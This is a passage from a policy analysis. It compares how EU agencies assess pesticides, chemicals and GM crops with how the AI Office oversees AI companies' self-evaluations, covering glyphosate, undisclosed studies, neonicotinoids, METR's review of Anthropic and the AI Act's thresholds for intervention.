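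Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, criticise the Commission for both writing and enforcing the digital laws while also negotiating trade and security with the governments whose companies it polices. They add that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. The five largest American platforms averaged more than one meeting a day with the Commission. These figures don't show whether the lobbying succeeded, but companies seldom increase spending on something they think is useless.

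The Commission also has its own industrial ambitions for AI. In June 2026 it confirmed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German engineering group Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. Forty-one centre-left members of Parliament raised concerns about a conflict of interest, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). In November Snabe presented his approach to the AI Board, Uuk reports. His job is to promote the use of AI, and he has no formal role in enforcement.

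### Would an outside assessor have changed these cases?

An assessment body outside the Commission would probably not have changed the outcome in either Google case. Officials had already done the analysis, and the delay came when the Commission's leaders had to act on it. If a separate body had published its findings, the public would have known about the delay at once instead of learning of it from leaks. That might have made the delay more politically damaging for von der Leyen. But the Commission has taken a long time to act on hazardous chemicals even though ECHA publishes its opinions.

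Separation would not have prevented Snabe's appointment either, although the safety scientists would no longer have worked for the institution that appointed him. The industry ties at EFSA arose even though the agency was already separate. Cooling-off periods and better checks on declarations address that problem, and the Commission could apply both to the Scientific Panel without creating a new body.

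An outside assessor could matter more when the Commission would not welcome a finding. Suppose the AI Office is evaluating an American model while the Commission is negotiating tariffs on European cars. Officials could narrow or postpone the evaluation, or leave the results unpublished, since the AI Act does not require publication. A separate agency could publish its results if it had the right to start evaluations, access to the models and a budget that the Commission could not easily cut. The Commission could still decline to act on them, but it would have to do so in public.

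The reported interventions have concerned fines, though, not scientific findings. The AI Office began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic less than three months after Trump's July threat, which suggests that trade pressure has not stopped it from scrutinizing American companies. Resisting that pressure will be harder if its evaluators find something that calls for a recall or a large fine. Zenner and Koomen want to take that decision away from the Commission too, by giving the power to investigate and fine AI providers to an agency more independent than EFSA or ECHA has ever been.

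## Who produces the evidence, and what happens when assessment is outsourced?

An agency can be independent of the Commission and still have little evidence of its own. For pesticides, EFSA relies on animal tests that companies pay for. A national authority drafts the assessment, and EFSA reviews the draft. The AI Office relies on AI companies in much the same way, and it has hired contractors for part of the technical work.

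### Glyphosate and its German assessors

A company that wants the EU to approve a pesticide's active substance, or to renew an approval, submits a dossier containing its studies and its interpretation of them. One member state, the rapporteur, evaluates the dossier and drafts a report. EFSA invites public comments on the draft, holds a meeting of national experts and publishes its conclusions. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee (RAC) gives a separate opinion on whether the substance needs a hazard classification. The Commission then proposes a decision to the member states.

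Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. When its approval came up for renewal, Germany was the rapporteur, and the German risk assessment institute, the BfR, wrote the part of the assessment on human health. The applicant was the Glyphosate Task Force, a group of manufacturers that included Monsanto.

In March 2015, while EFSA was still reviewing the German draft, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, concluded that glyphosate probably causes cancer in humans. Eight months later EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to.

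| | IARC, March 2015 | EFSA, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans |
| What they assessed | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| Studies | Publicly available ones | Public ones and unpublished company studies |
| Evidence from people | Limited | Very limited |
| Evidence from animals | Sufficient | No evidence of carcinogenicity in rats or mice |

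IARC and EFSA reviewed different sets of studies and interpreted some of the same animal data differently. People often explain their disagreement by saying that IARC assesses hazards and EFSA assesses risks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because EFSA rejected the hazard itself.

Suppose researchers give low, medium and high doses of a chemical to three groups of 50 mice and keep a fourth group of 50 as a control. Four mice get a rare tumour, all in the high-dose group. If the analysis compares only that group with the control group, the chance of all four tumours falling in the high-dose group would be about 6% if the chemical had no effect, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. A trend test uses all four groups, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. IARC gave weight to trend tests. EFSA's reviewers gave more weight to comparisons with the control group,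 and to whether other studies had found the same tumours and whether the tumours appeared only at very high doses. Both approaches are scientific, but choosing between them partly means deciding how many false alarms to accept.

In March 2017, RAC also declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. That November, after proposals for a longer renewal had failed, 18 of the 28 governments voted to renew the approval for five years. The proposal would not have reached a qualified majority without Germany, whose agriculture minister voted in favour over the objections of the environment minister. The BfR, the German institute that drafted the health assessment, is independent in its scientific work but belongs to the agriculture ministry's portfolio. The EU separates assessment from decisions at its own level but lets each member state decide how to organise the two tasks.

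### The copied passages

In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (2019), Stefan Weber, a plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at the Austrian environmental group Global 2000, compared the German report with the manufacturers' application. They classed 50.1% of the text in some chapters as plagiarism. EcoWatch's *EU Approval of Glyphosate Based on Review That Plagiarized Monsanto Studies* reports that these were the chapters on published studies of health risks, and that the two men found no plagiarism elsewhere.

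Copying was a particular problem in those chapters because they covered the published studies, the part of the evidence that the companies did not control and that IARC relied on. According to Quartz's *A plagiarism scandal rocking the EU*, the copied text included judgments of the studies' relevance and reliability as well as descriptions of their design and results. Copying a correct description of an experiment saves time and does little harm, but when an official copies the applicant's verdict on whether to trust the experiment, readers can't tell whether anyone in government reached that verdict independently. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found that the BfR had even taken its account of its own assessment method from the application.

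The BfR replied that the draft was not the main basis for the conclusion on cancer. After IARC published its full findings, the institute went back to the original studies and wrote an addendum. National experts discussed the addendum with IARC, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and others, and EFSA drew on those discussions. This is a good answer to the charge that the manufacturers wrote the EU's verdict, but a weaker defence of the drafting process, because the BfR took this second look only after another body had contradicted its first assessment.

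### Four countries instead of one

For the next renewal, the Commission replaced the single rapporteur with a group of four: France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden. In its 2021 draft, the group again found no grounds to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. RAC agreed in 2022. In July 2023, EFSA reported no critical area of concern, though it listed several gaps in the data.

The copying probably did not change the outcome on cancer. Four other authorities checked each other's work and reached the same view as the BfR. But they started from another dossier compiled by manufacturers, and having more assessors would not make up for any study that none of them had seen.

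In October and November 2023, the governments failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval alone, for ten years. It later refused a request from the campaign group PAN Europe and five partners to review that decision. The groups said they would go to court (Agence Europe, *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice*).

The EU General Court has already ruled on an earlier step, the Commission's 2022 decision to extend the old approval by a year because the four-country assessment was running late. The German foundation Aurelia Stiftung asked the Commission to review the extension and sued when it refused. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, intervened on the Commission's side (EU General Court's *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025)). Environmental groups brought similar cases over two fungicides, boscalid and dimoxystrobin.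 In November 2025 the court ruled for Aurelia and the environmental groups. It held that such extensions are provisional and exceptional, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*.

Before it extends an approval, the Commission must make sure that the applicant did not cause or contribute to the delay. The Court of Justice of the EU explains that an applicant may have contributed, for example by supplying inadequate data, even if the authorities were also slow. Otherwise a company could benefit from a poor dossier, because its product would stay on the market while officials asked for better studies. The judgment annulled the Commission's refusals to review the extensions but did not affect the ten-year renewal.

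### Studies that companies left out

EU law has required pesticide companies for three decades to report the studies they have done. Two Swedish researchers, Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, tested whether companies comply. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) reported that the EU dossier lacked a 2001 study on a glyphosate salt and brain development, although the study had found changed motor activity in young rats. Syngenta, one of the applicants for glyphosate, had sponsored it.

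To find out how common this was, Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, checked European files against those of the American regulator, the EPA. They looked only at tests in which laboratories dose female rats during pregnancy and nursing and then examine the brains and behaviour of the young. From the tests of this kind that companies had given to the EPA, they selected those for which they could also see an EU dossier, and searched the latest dossier for each one. Where a study was missing, they checked the later assessment reports to see whether and how the European authorities had learned of it.

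Companies left nine of the 35 studies (26%) out of the EU dossiers, and none of those dossiers gave a reason. Four of the nine substances were in products on sale in Sweden when the laboratory reported its results. No company told the Swedish authorities about the studies, though EU law also requires companies to report new evidence of harm after approval.

| What the missing study did or could do | Substances |
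|---|---|
| Changed a safety limit, a hazard classification or an approval once assessors had it | Abamectin, ethoprophos, pymetrozine |
| Could change a limit or a classification | Fenamidone, fluazinam, the glyphosate salt, pyridaben |
| Had no effect | Fenamiphos |
| Unknown | Buprofezin |

The EU approved the insecticide abamectin without seeing two studies from Syngenta's laboratory, a 2005 test and a 2007 repeat. Austria, the rapporteur for the renewal, obtained them only after asking Syngenta between 2016 and 2018. EFSA then used them to set lower safety limits. Some uses, such as on apples, could expose people to more than the new limits allow, and authorities will restrict or end those uses.

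Mie and Rudén are cautious about attributing motive, because in several cases the company that applied for renewal had not paid for the study and may not have had the report. But seven of the eight sponsors they could identify had been among the original applicants for EU approval. Their method can't detect a study that a company withheld from both regulators, and nobody knows whether the 26% figure holds for other kinds of test. European authorities learned of four of the missing studies without the researchers' help. EFSA or the rapporteur learned of the other five from Mie and Rudén, who had compared public files.

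Reading the full study matters as well as knowing that it exists. In six cases, the researchers could compare the laboratory's conclusion with a regulator's. In four, the regulator's figure for the highest dose that did not harm the young was lower than the laboratory's. For ethoprophos, another insecticide, the EPA found behavioural effects at every dose, while EU assessors recorded none when they looked at the same study in 2005.

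Missing evidence on industrial chemicals is easier to detect than an undisclosed pesticide study, because assessors can see a gap in a REACH registration file and ask the company to fill it. The BfR and Germany's environment agency checked the files for chemicals sold in the largest volumes, at least 1,000 tonnes a year. About a third lacked required information on at least one property, with no acceptable justification. Companies may replace a test with an argument, such as a comparison with a similar chemical, so the agencies also had to judge many such arguments, which varied in quality. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of files that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%.

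### The 2019 transparency law

Before 2019, outsiders could not even check the studies that companies did submit. EFSA had refused to release parts of the companies' cancer studies on glyphosate, until the General Court annulled its refusals in March 2019. The EU legislators were already changing the rules. Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, amends the basic food law in four main ways:

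- **Notification.** A company must tell EFSA about a study before it starts, and so must the laboratory. If the company later leaves the study out of its application without a valid reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid, and the company loses at least six months.
- **Publication.** EFSA publishes the studies behind an application early in the assessment. A company can ask it to keep certain items secret, such as a manufacturing process, but has to show that disclosure would do significant harm, and EFSA decides.
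- **Consultation.** Anyone can comment on the published data and point to other studies.
- **Verification.** In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study of its own.

Under the notification rule, comparing the studies that laboratories report with those a company submits reveals any the company has left out. The rule is weaker when a company uses a laboratory outside the EU, because the duty to report binds that laboratory only if its government has agreed to it.

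Mie and Rudén think the rule effectively ends non-disclosure for studies begun since March 2021, provided that EFSA enforces it strictly. They are judging the rule's design, and no one has yet repeated their comparison for newer studies. The rule does not cover older studies. Only four of the 318 conventional pesticide substances approved in the EU had received their first approval in the previous five years, and companies seldom repeat old studies for a renewal, so for many years most of the evidence will predate the rule. The rule did not apply to the current glyphosate dossier either, because the manufacturers submitted it in 2020.

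The two researchers propose going further. Inspectors who visit test laboratories can already ask for lists of past studies, and regulators could compare those lists with the dossiers. Public authorities could commission the tests and charge the companies, which would also stop companies from shaping how the tests are designed. In one case, Bayer tested a different strain of rat from the one the EPA had asked for. The researchers also want penalties for withholding safety data. GlaxoSmithKline paid about $243 million in the United States for withholding such data on a diabetes drug, but the researchers know of no EU country that has punished a pesticide company for doing so.

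### AI companies test their own models

AI companies also produce most of the evidence about their own products. They choose the tests, run them and write up the results. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from AI systems automating its research was low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the report that May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse and people are bad at estimating what it asked about.

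Anthropic's next report, in August, fared better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could make that judgment because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data.

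### The AI Office's contractors

Under Article 92(2) of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These experts must meet the criteria for members of the Scientific Panel, including independence from any AI provider. In 2025 the Office sought contractors for the groundwork through a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance on AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If all the contracts run for three years, like the one whose term is public, the tender is worth about €3 million a year.

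Five of the tender's six lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents. According to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors on the first five will model how the harm could occur, propose thresholds, write tests that only the Commission can see, run complex evaluations on demand and brief the Office on new developments.

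A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI's partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and the consortium has three subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for work on manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had earlier helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, won work on sociotechnical risks.

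Hiring specialists makes sense for an office with about 40 safety staff, and the private tests are useful because a company can't train its model to pass a test it has never seen. But the contractors' role in setting thresholds is harder to justify, because they are helping to make a value judgment before the Commission has set any public standard of acceptable risk. EFSA's experts made similar choices about bisphenol A, but in published opinions.

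The contractors' other clients also matter. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), names SecureBio, METR and the consultancy Accenture among the evaluators it works with. METR gives the AI Office technical assistance, while AI companies give METR access to their models and free usage. The Office could therefore end up asking SecureBio to test an Anthropic model for biological risks while SecureBio also works with Anthropic. This would not necessarily distort the results, and few groups could do the work. But the tender notice, which describes the tasks in some detail, does not specify which ties to AI companies would rule out a bidder. For each lot, the Office could apply the Scientific Panel's rule on contracts with providers to the firms it pays.

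### METR at Anthropic

In the fullest outside assessment of an AI company so far, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

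METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. On that index, the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

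Readers can't tell whether 1.1 or 2.9 is nearer the truth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence, by METR's account, had several plausible interpretations. With glyphosate, two expert bodies disagreed about overlapping data, and outsiders could eventually study both interpretations, whereas here only METR and Anthropic can interpret most of the key evidence.

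In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, so it had no more access than the public. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

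METR has openly described how such arrangements affect an evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and discloses that any of the four could have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that it will criticise a company that gives it access. Even so, an evaluator that a company can exclude next year has a reason to be selective about which objections it raises.

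The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant can publish a one-page opinion on confidential books because there are known standards to check them against. Without such standards, an evaluator is offering expert judgment, which other experts can't test unless they see the evidence. Toxicologists disagreed about glyphosate despite decades of standard test guidelines for pesticides.

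### Which food-law remedies the AI Office could copy

Advance notification would address selective reporting, which is probably a worse problem in AI than in toxicology. A rat study takes months or years, and repeating one is expensive. A company can run an AI test many times in a week with small changes and report the run it likes best. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one run, five runs give about a 67% chance of at least one reassuring result. The Office could not reasonably ask providers to register every test an engineer runs, but it could ask them to register the tests they intend to rely on in their safety reports, with the number of runs and the scoring rule, before they start. The pesticide rule also works because a separate laboratory reports the same study. AI companies do much of their testing in-house, so the Office would have to check the register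 against computer logs instead.

The most useful confidentiality rule to copy from food law is that a public body decides what stays secret. EFSA rules on companies' requests for secrecy, whereas Anthropic itself decided what to redact from METR's report. Food law's list of what to publish can't simply be copied, because a detailed test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might teach readers something dangerous, while a toxicity study doesn't teach anyone to make a poison. Anthropic, however, justified its redactions on competitive grounds. A public body could hold the complete evidence, let a second group of cleared experts review it, and publish everything except what it agrees is dangerous or a genuine trade secret.

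The Office can produce its own evidence more easily than EFSA can. EFSA would need years and a large budget to repeat the main animal studies on a pesticide. With access to a model, the Office's evaluators can repeat many of a provider's tests in days, and its contractors are already writing new ones. Such tests help answer questions about what a model can do, but they would not have helped much with METR's question about Anthropic's research, because the evidence was in the company's internal records.

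The AI Act is already stricter than pesticide law about false or missing information. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for. Mie and Rudén found the missing pesticide studies because a second regulator had received them, and the Office could make the same comparison by exchanging lists of evaluations with government testers in Britain and the United States.

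## Does separation make decisions more precautionary?

Assessors rarely have all the evidence they want, so someone has to decide whether to act without it. Defenders of separation expect scientists to report their doubts freely when someone else decides, and expect accountable politicians to err on the side of safety. Critics expect scientists to insist on proof, and politicians to do nothing in the meantime and say they are following the science.

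### Neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply as a coating on seeds. The growing plant takes up the chemical, and some of it reaches the nectar and pollen. In March 2012 the journal *Science* published two studies suggesting that ordinary doses could seriously harm colonies of honeybees and bumblebees. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Commission asked EFSA within days whether bees in European fields were exposed to such doses. On 25 April it asked EFSA to complete a new assessment of the risk to bees by the end of the year.

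EFSA answered the narrower question in June by calling for more research at other exposure levels. The Commission could have insisted on proof and waited for that research, but it kept to its deadline. In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks to honeybees from dust that drifts off treated seed during sowing, and from the nectar and pollen of crops such as oilseed rape. It also listed many questions it lacked the data to answer, including the long-term effects on colonies and the effects on other pollinators.

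National governments then failed to reach a qualified majority for or against restrictions, and the Commission adopted them alone in May 2013. It banned three neonicotinoids on around 100 crops, except in greenhouses and for spraying after flowering.

Bayer argued in court that the Commission had rushed. The judges agreed that EFSA could probably have produced a better assessment with more time, and that a quick one might fail to rule out risks that did not exist. They held that the Commission could accept this, and that "an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required" where the science is uncertain. The Commission needed solid evidence that "may reasonably raise doubts" about whether the substances still met the legal criteria, but the evidence did not have to be conclusive. The court also ruled that the Commission may open a review at any time, with or without new science. A Bayer spokesperson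 told Insurance Journal (2021) that the judgment gave the Commission "almost carte blanche", which is an exaggeration because the evidence still has to be solid.

EFSA was cautious too. Bayer complained that EFSA had relied on its own 2012 opinion about bees instead of the official testing guidance. EFSA had found weaknesses in that guidance that could hide risks, and the court let it use the opinion. So in 2013 both the assessor and the Commission were more cautious than many of the governments.

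The governments changed their position in 2018. EFSA had updated its assessment using its 2013 guidance on bees, which the governments had never fully endorsed, and confirmed a risk from most outdoor uses. A qualified majority then backed a ban on all outdoor use. Several countries later made exceptions. France allowed coated sugar beet seed again after a virus spread by aphids damaged the crop, and EFSA said it would examine 21 such emergency authorisations, according to Bloomberg's *Bayer Loses Fight Over Chemicals EU Blamed for Killing Bees* (2021). In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that countries could not use the emergency procedure to allow treated seeds that the EU had expressly banned.

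The neonicotinoid case is the best evidence for the defenders' prediction. EFSA reported the risks and the gaps in the data, and the Commission took responsibility for acting on them. But Parliament and the Council had also tightened the law. Since 2011, approval of a pesticide has required evidence that honeybees' exposure is negligible or that there is no unacceptable effect on their colonies. Without that change, the same gaps would have been a much weaker reason to act.

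The courts do not force the Commission to be as cautious as EFSA. EFSA found that another insecticide, cypermethrin, posed high risks to bees and aquatic life, but the Commission renewed the insecticide's approval in 2021 with conditions meant to reduce exposure. PAN Europe argued that this breached the precautionary principle. The General Court dismissed the case, according to Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*.

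### Chromium trioxide

Chromium trioxide gives metal a hard, shiny coating, and it causes cancer in workers who breathe it. Companies need an authorisation under REACH to use it. In 2015, a group of suppliers applied on behalf of many firms for uses ranging from car parts to aircraft.

ECHA's committees reported in 2016 that the data on workers' exposure were weak. They also could not rule out that safer alternatives existed for some of the products covered by the broad application. They proposed conditions and a limited term rather than advising the Commission to refuse. The Commission granted the authorisation at the end of 2020.

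The European Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of the decision. The Commission had weighed the benefits against the risks using an inadequate risk assessment and deficient information on alternatives, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a summary of the case. Applicants must now describe each use precisely enough for a meaningful comparison with the alternatives, and their exposure data must represent all the sites they cover.

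In this case the assessors were slightly more cautious than the manager. Neither prediction fits well. The scientists did not insist on proof of harm, and they reported their doubts, but the Commission authorised the uses anyway. It had done something similar before. ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021) recounts that Sweden persuaded the General Court in 2019 to annul an authorisation for lead chromates, used in paint, and that the Commission lost its appeal two years later. ClientEarth calls the chromium trioxide decision the tip of the iceberg. That claim has some support, because the Commission's own check found 12 other pending applications that did not meet the court's standard.

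The annulment did not make workers safer, at least at first. The court kept the authorisation in force for a year so that the Commission could replace it, but the Commission missed the deadline. Companies covered by the original application can therefore keep using the chemical until there is a new decision, and the authorisation's conditions no longer bind them. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) confirms this, and adds that in a similar earlier case the company voluntarily kept at least some of the safeguards.

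Missing data counted against the product in both the Bayer judgment, where it helped to justify a restriction on neonicotinoids, and the chromium trioxide judgment, where it made a permission unlawful. Legislators had put the burden of proof mainly on companies in both fields, and judges enforced it. That burden explains the two results better than the separation of EFSA and ECHA from the Commission does, because a single body would have had to apply the same burden and answer to the same courts.

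### Genetically modified crops

EFSA assesses each genetically modified (GM) food or feed product and usually finds it as safe as its conventional counterpart. The Commission then drafts an authorisation, and the member states vote on it. In a 2015 review of the procedure, the Commission reported that member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against an authorisation since the current law took effect, so the Commission had adopted each one alone.

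The governments that vote no are more cautious than EFSA, and the Commission follows EFSA. But the overall result is hard to call precautionary, because a minister can vote against a GM soybean, or abstain, knowing that the Commission will authorise it and take the blame. The Commission can reply that EFSA found the soybean safe. This is close to what critics of separation predict, except that the scientists are not insisting on proof of harm. They have given a clear answer, and no elected politician wants to take responsibility for the decision that follows.

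The Commission has been far more hesitant about letting farmers grow GM crops. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to have its insect-resistant maize 1507 approved for cultivation. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005, and the Commission asked it for updates several times. In 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers discussed the maize in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but under the weighted voting of the time the opponents had too few votes to block it. The Commission still did not approve it. EFSA gave favourable opinions on both imports and this maize, so the difference in treatment came from the politicians.

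In 2015 the EU let each country ban the cultivation of GM crops on its territory for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half of them did. This let governments say openly that their objection was political. But legislators have since made it easier to market plants produced with newer gene-editing methods, under rules adopted in June and announced in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants that breeders could also have produced conventionally are exempt from most of the GM rules, including the case-by-case risk assessment. Elected politicians therefore decided how much caution these plants need before EFSA had any particular plant to assess.

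### Europe and the United States

In the United States, agencies such as the EPA both assess risks and decide what to do about them. If separation made regulators more cautious, we might expect European rules to be stricter than American ones.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to compare the two without picking famous cases. They pooled the lists of risks they could find in three decades of research, merged the duplicates, and drew 100 risks at random from the 2,878 that remained. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers couldn't tell. A risk on which the United States was stricter for 20 years and Europe for the next 15 would average (15 − 20) ÷ 35, or about −0.14.

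The average score over all 100 risks was close to zero. On 33 of them, the two sides were equally strict throughout. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14. In the version that gave less weight to uncertain scores, the average moved 0.06 points towards Europe between the first five years and the last five. Three of the 100 risks switching fully from an American lead to a European one would have the same effect, because each switch adds 2 points to the total.

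*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book by members of the same team and others, added detailed case studies. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) summarises the results. Europe became more cautious about GM food, toxic chemicals and climate change. The United States became more cautious about tobacco smoke, fine particles in the air, terrorism and BSE, the disease whose mishandling led Europe to separate assessment from management. American regulators were stricter about British beef and blood donors who might carry the human form of the disease.

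David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) disagrees, arguing that American rules were stricter until about 1990 and that European rules then became stricter. Vogel attributes the change to public opinion, political leaders and the criteria governments use to judge policies. Wiener and colleagues object that Vogel chose prominent cases, and that only five of their 100 risks show a full reversal of this kind. Vogel replies that important risks should count for more. The random sample is better evidence about regulation as a whole, but it gives a minor risk the same weight as smoking, so it can't rule out that Europe became stricter on the risks people care about most.

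Neither side's research provides much evidence about institutional design. The scores end in 2004, when EFSA had been working for about two years and ECHA did not exist. "Europe" in the sample often means a single country, because the researchers looked for the strictest national rules as well as EU ones. They scored rules as written and did not check enforcement. They had no information on 12 of the risks and scored them as ties, which pushes the result towards no difference. Even with perfect data, comparing the United States and the EU couldn't isolate the effect of any one feature, because the two systems differ in their courts, legislatures and use of cost-benefit analysis.

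The research does suggest that broad regulatory systems in general don't have a large effect on precaution. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, concluded that precaution depends more on the particular risk than on the regulatory regime. The EU's history also supports this. In the case that led to the *Pfizer* judgment, the Council banned an antibiotic in animal feed against the advice of its scientists, years before the EU set up a separate agency for scientific advice.

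### Delay

A slow procedure can undo a cautious rule, because a hazardous product that is already in use usually stays in use until someone decides otherwise. These are the times in four cases:

| Case | Time to assess | Time from assessment to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neonicotinoids, first restrictions | Nearly 9 months | 4 months |
| Titanium dioxide in food, final reassessment | 14 months | 8 months |
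| Chromium trioxide, original application | About 16 months | More than 4 years |
| GM maize 1507, cultivation | About 4 years | No decision 9 years later |

Four well-known cases are not enough to estimate an average delay, but in the two slowest, most of the wait came after the scientists had finished. Although handing the work from one body to another probably adds some time, it does not explain the four-year wait for the Commission to act on chromium trioxide.

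The neonicotinoid assessment was fast because the Commission set a deadline and accepted an incomplete answer. The pesticide law allows EFSA three months for such a review, and the Commission gave it about eight. The General Court found that period "neither excessively short nor unusual", according to the Court of Justice of the EU.

The effect of delay also depends on whether a product needs approval before it can be used. Chromium trioxide was already in use, so it stayed in factories during the long wait, while maize 1507 needed approval first and stayed out of fields. General-purpose AI models do not need the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model would remain available during a slow assessment, as chromium trioxide did.

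### The food and feed simplification proposal

The Commission cites EFSA's backlog of pesticide reviews as a reason to do fewer of them. At present the EU approves a pesticide's active substance for a limited period, generally 10 to 15 years, and then reassesses it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making most approvals unlimited, as part of a package of changes to food and feed law known as Omnibus X. It argues that regulators could then concentrate on the substances that pose real risks, and that administrative costs would fall by roughly 25 to 35%, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026).

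The package would also let countries keep using a banned pesticide for up to three years where farmers have no alternative (Thin 2026, in *X Marks The Spot*, a newsletter critical of the plan). But the Commission wants to be stricter on imported food, cutting the permitted residues of especially hazardous pesticides to "technical zero".

An expiry date makes reassessment automatic. Without one, somebody has to decide to reopen a case, which the Commission can do at any time under the Bayer judgment. The proposal would therefore make precaution depend more on the Commission's willingness to ask EFSA for reviews whose results may be unwelcome. The Commission acted quickly on neonicotinoids, but its handling of chromium trioxide gives less reason for confidence.

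In September 2026, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked Parliament to pause the package until there is an independent study of its effects. According to their letter, as reported in Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), EFSA told a national parliamentarian that a modest increase in its resources could significantly speed up work on the backlog. If so, the EU could reduce the backlog by paying for more assessors instead of ending routine reassessment.

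The member states have already softened the proposal. Their position of 30 September would give unlimited approvals only to low-risk substances. Most others would get 15-year approvals, renewable for 25 years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). The governments hoped for a deal with Parliament by the end of the year, but Parliament has put off its vote until 2027 (Boursorama's *Pesticides*, 2026).

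### How much suspicion the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires very little suspicion before an investigation. The Commission can demand information without any sign of danger, and the AI Office can evaluate a model without waiting for a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The Panel needs only a "reason to suspect" a concrete risk to issue an alert.

The European Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It has no obvious way to avoid this requirement by ordering the provider to comply with the Act instead. In the consolidated text the Commission publishes, its power to order compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It does not refer to Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The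 Commission can still fine a provider for breaching those duties.

The threshold leaves room for precaution because a concern requires less than proof. It resembles the test in the Bayer case, where solid evidence had to raise reasonable doubts but did not have to resolve them. But suppose evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results are inconclusive. Under the AI Act, the model stays available unless the Commission can show that the doubt amounts to a substantiated concern, whereas doubt alone would keep a food additive off the market.

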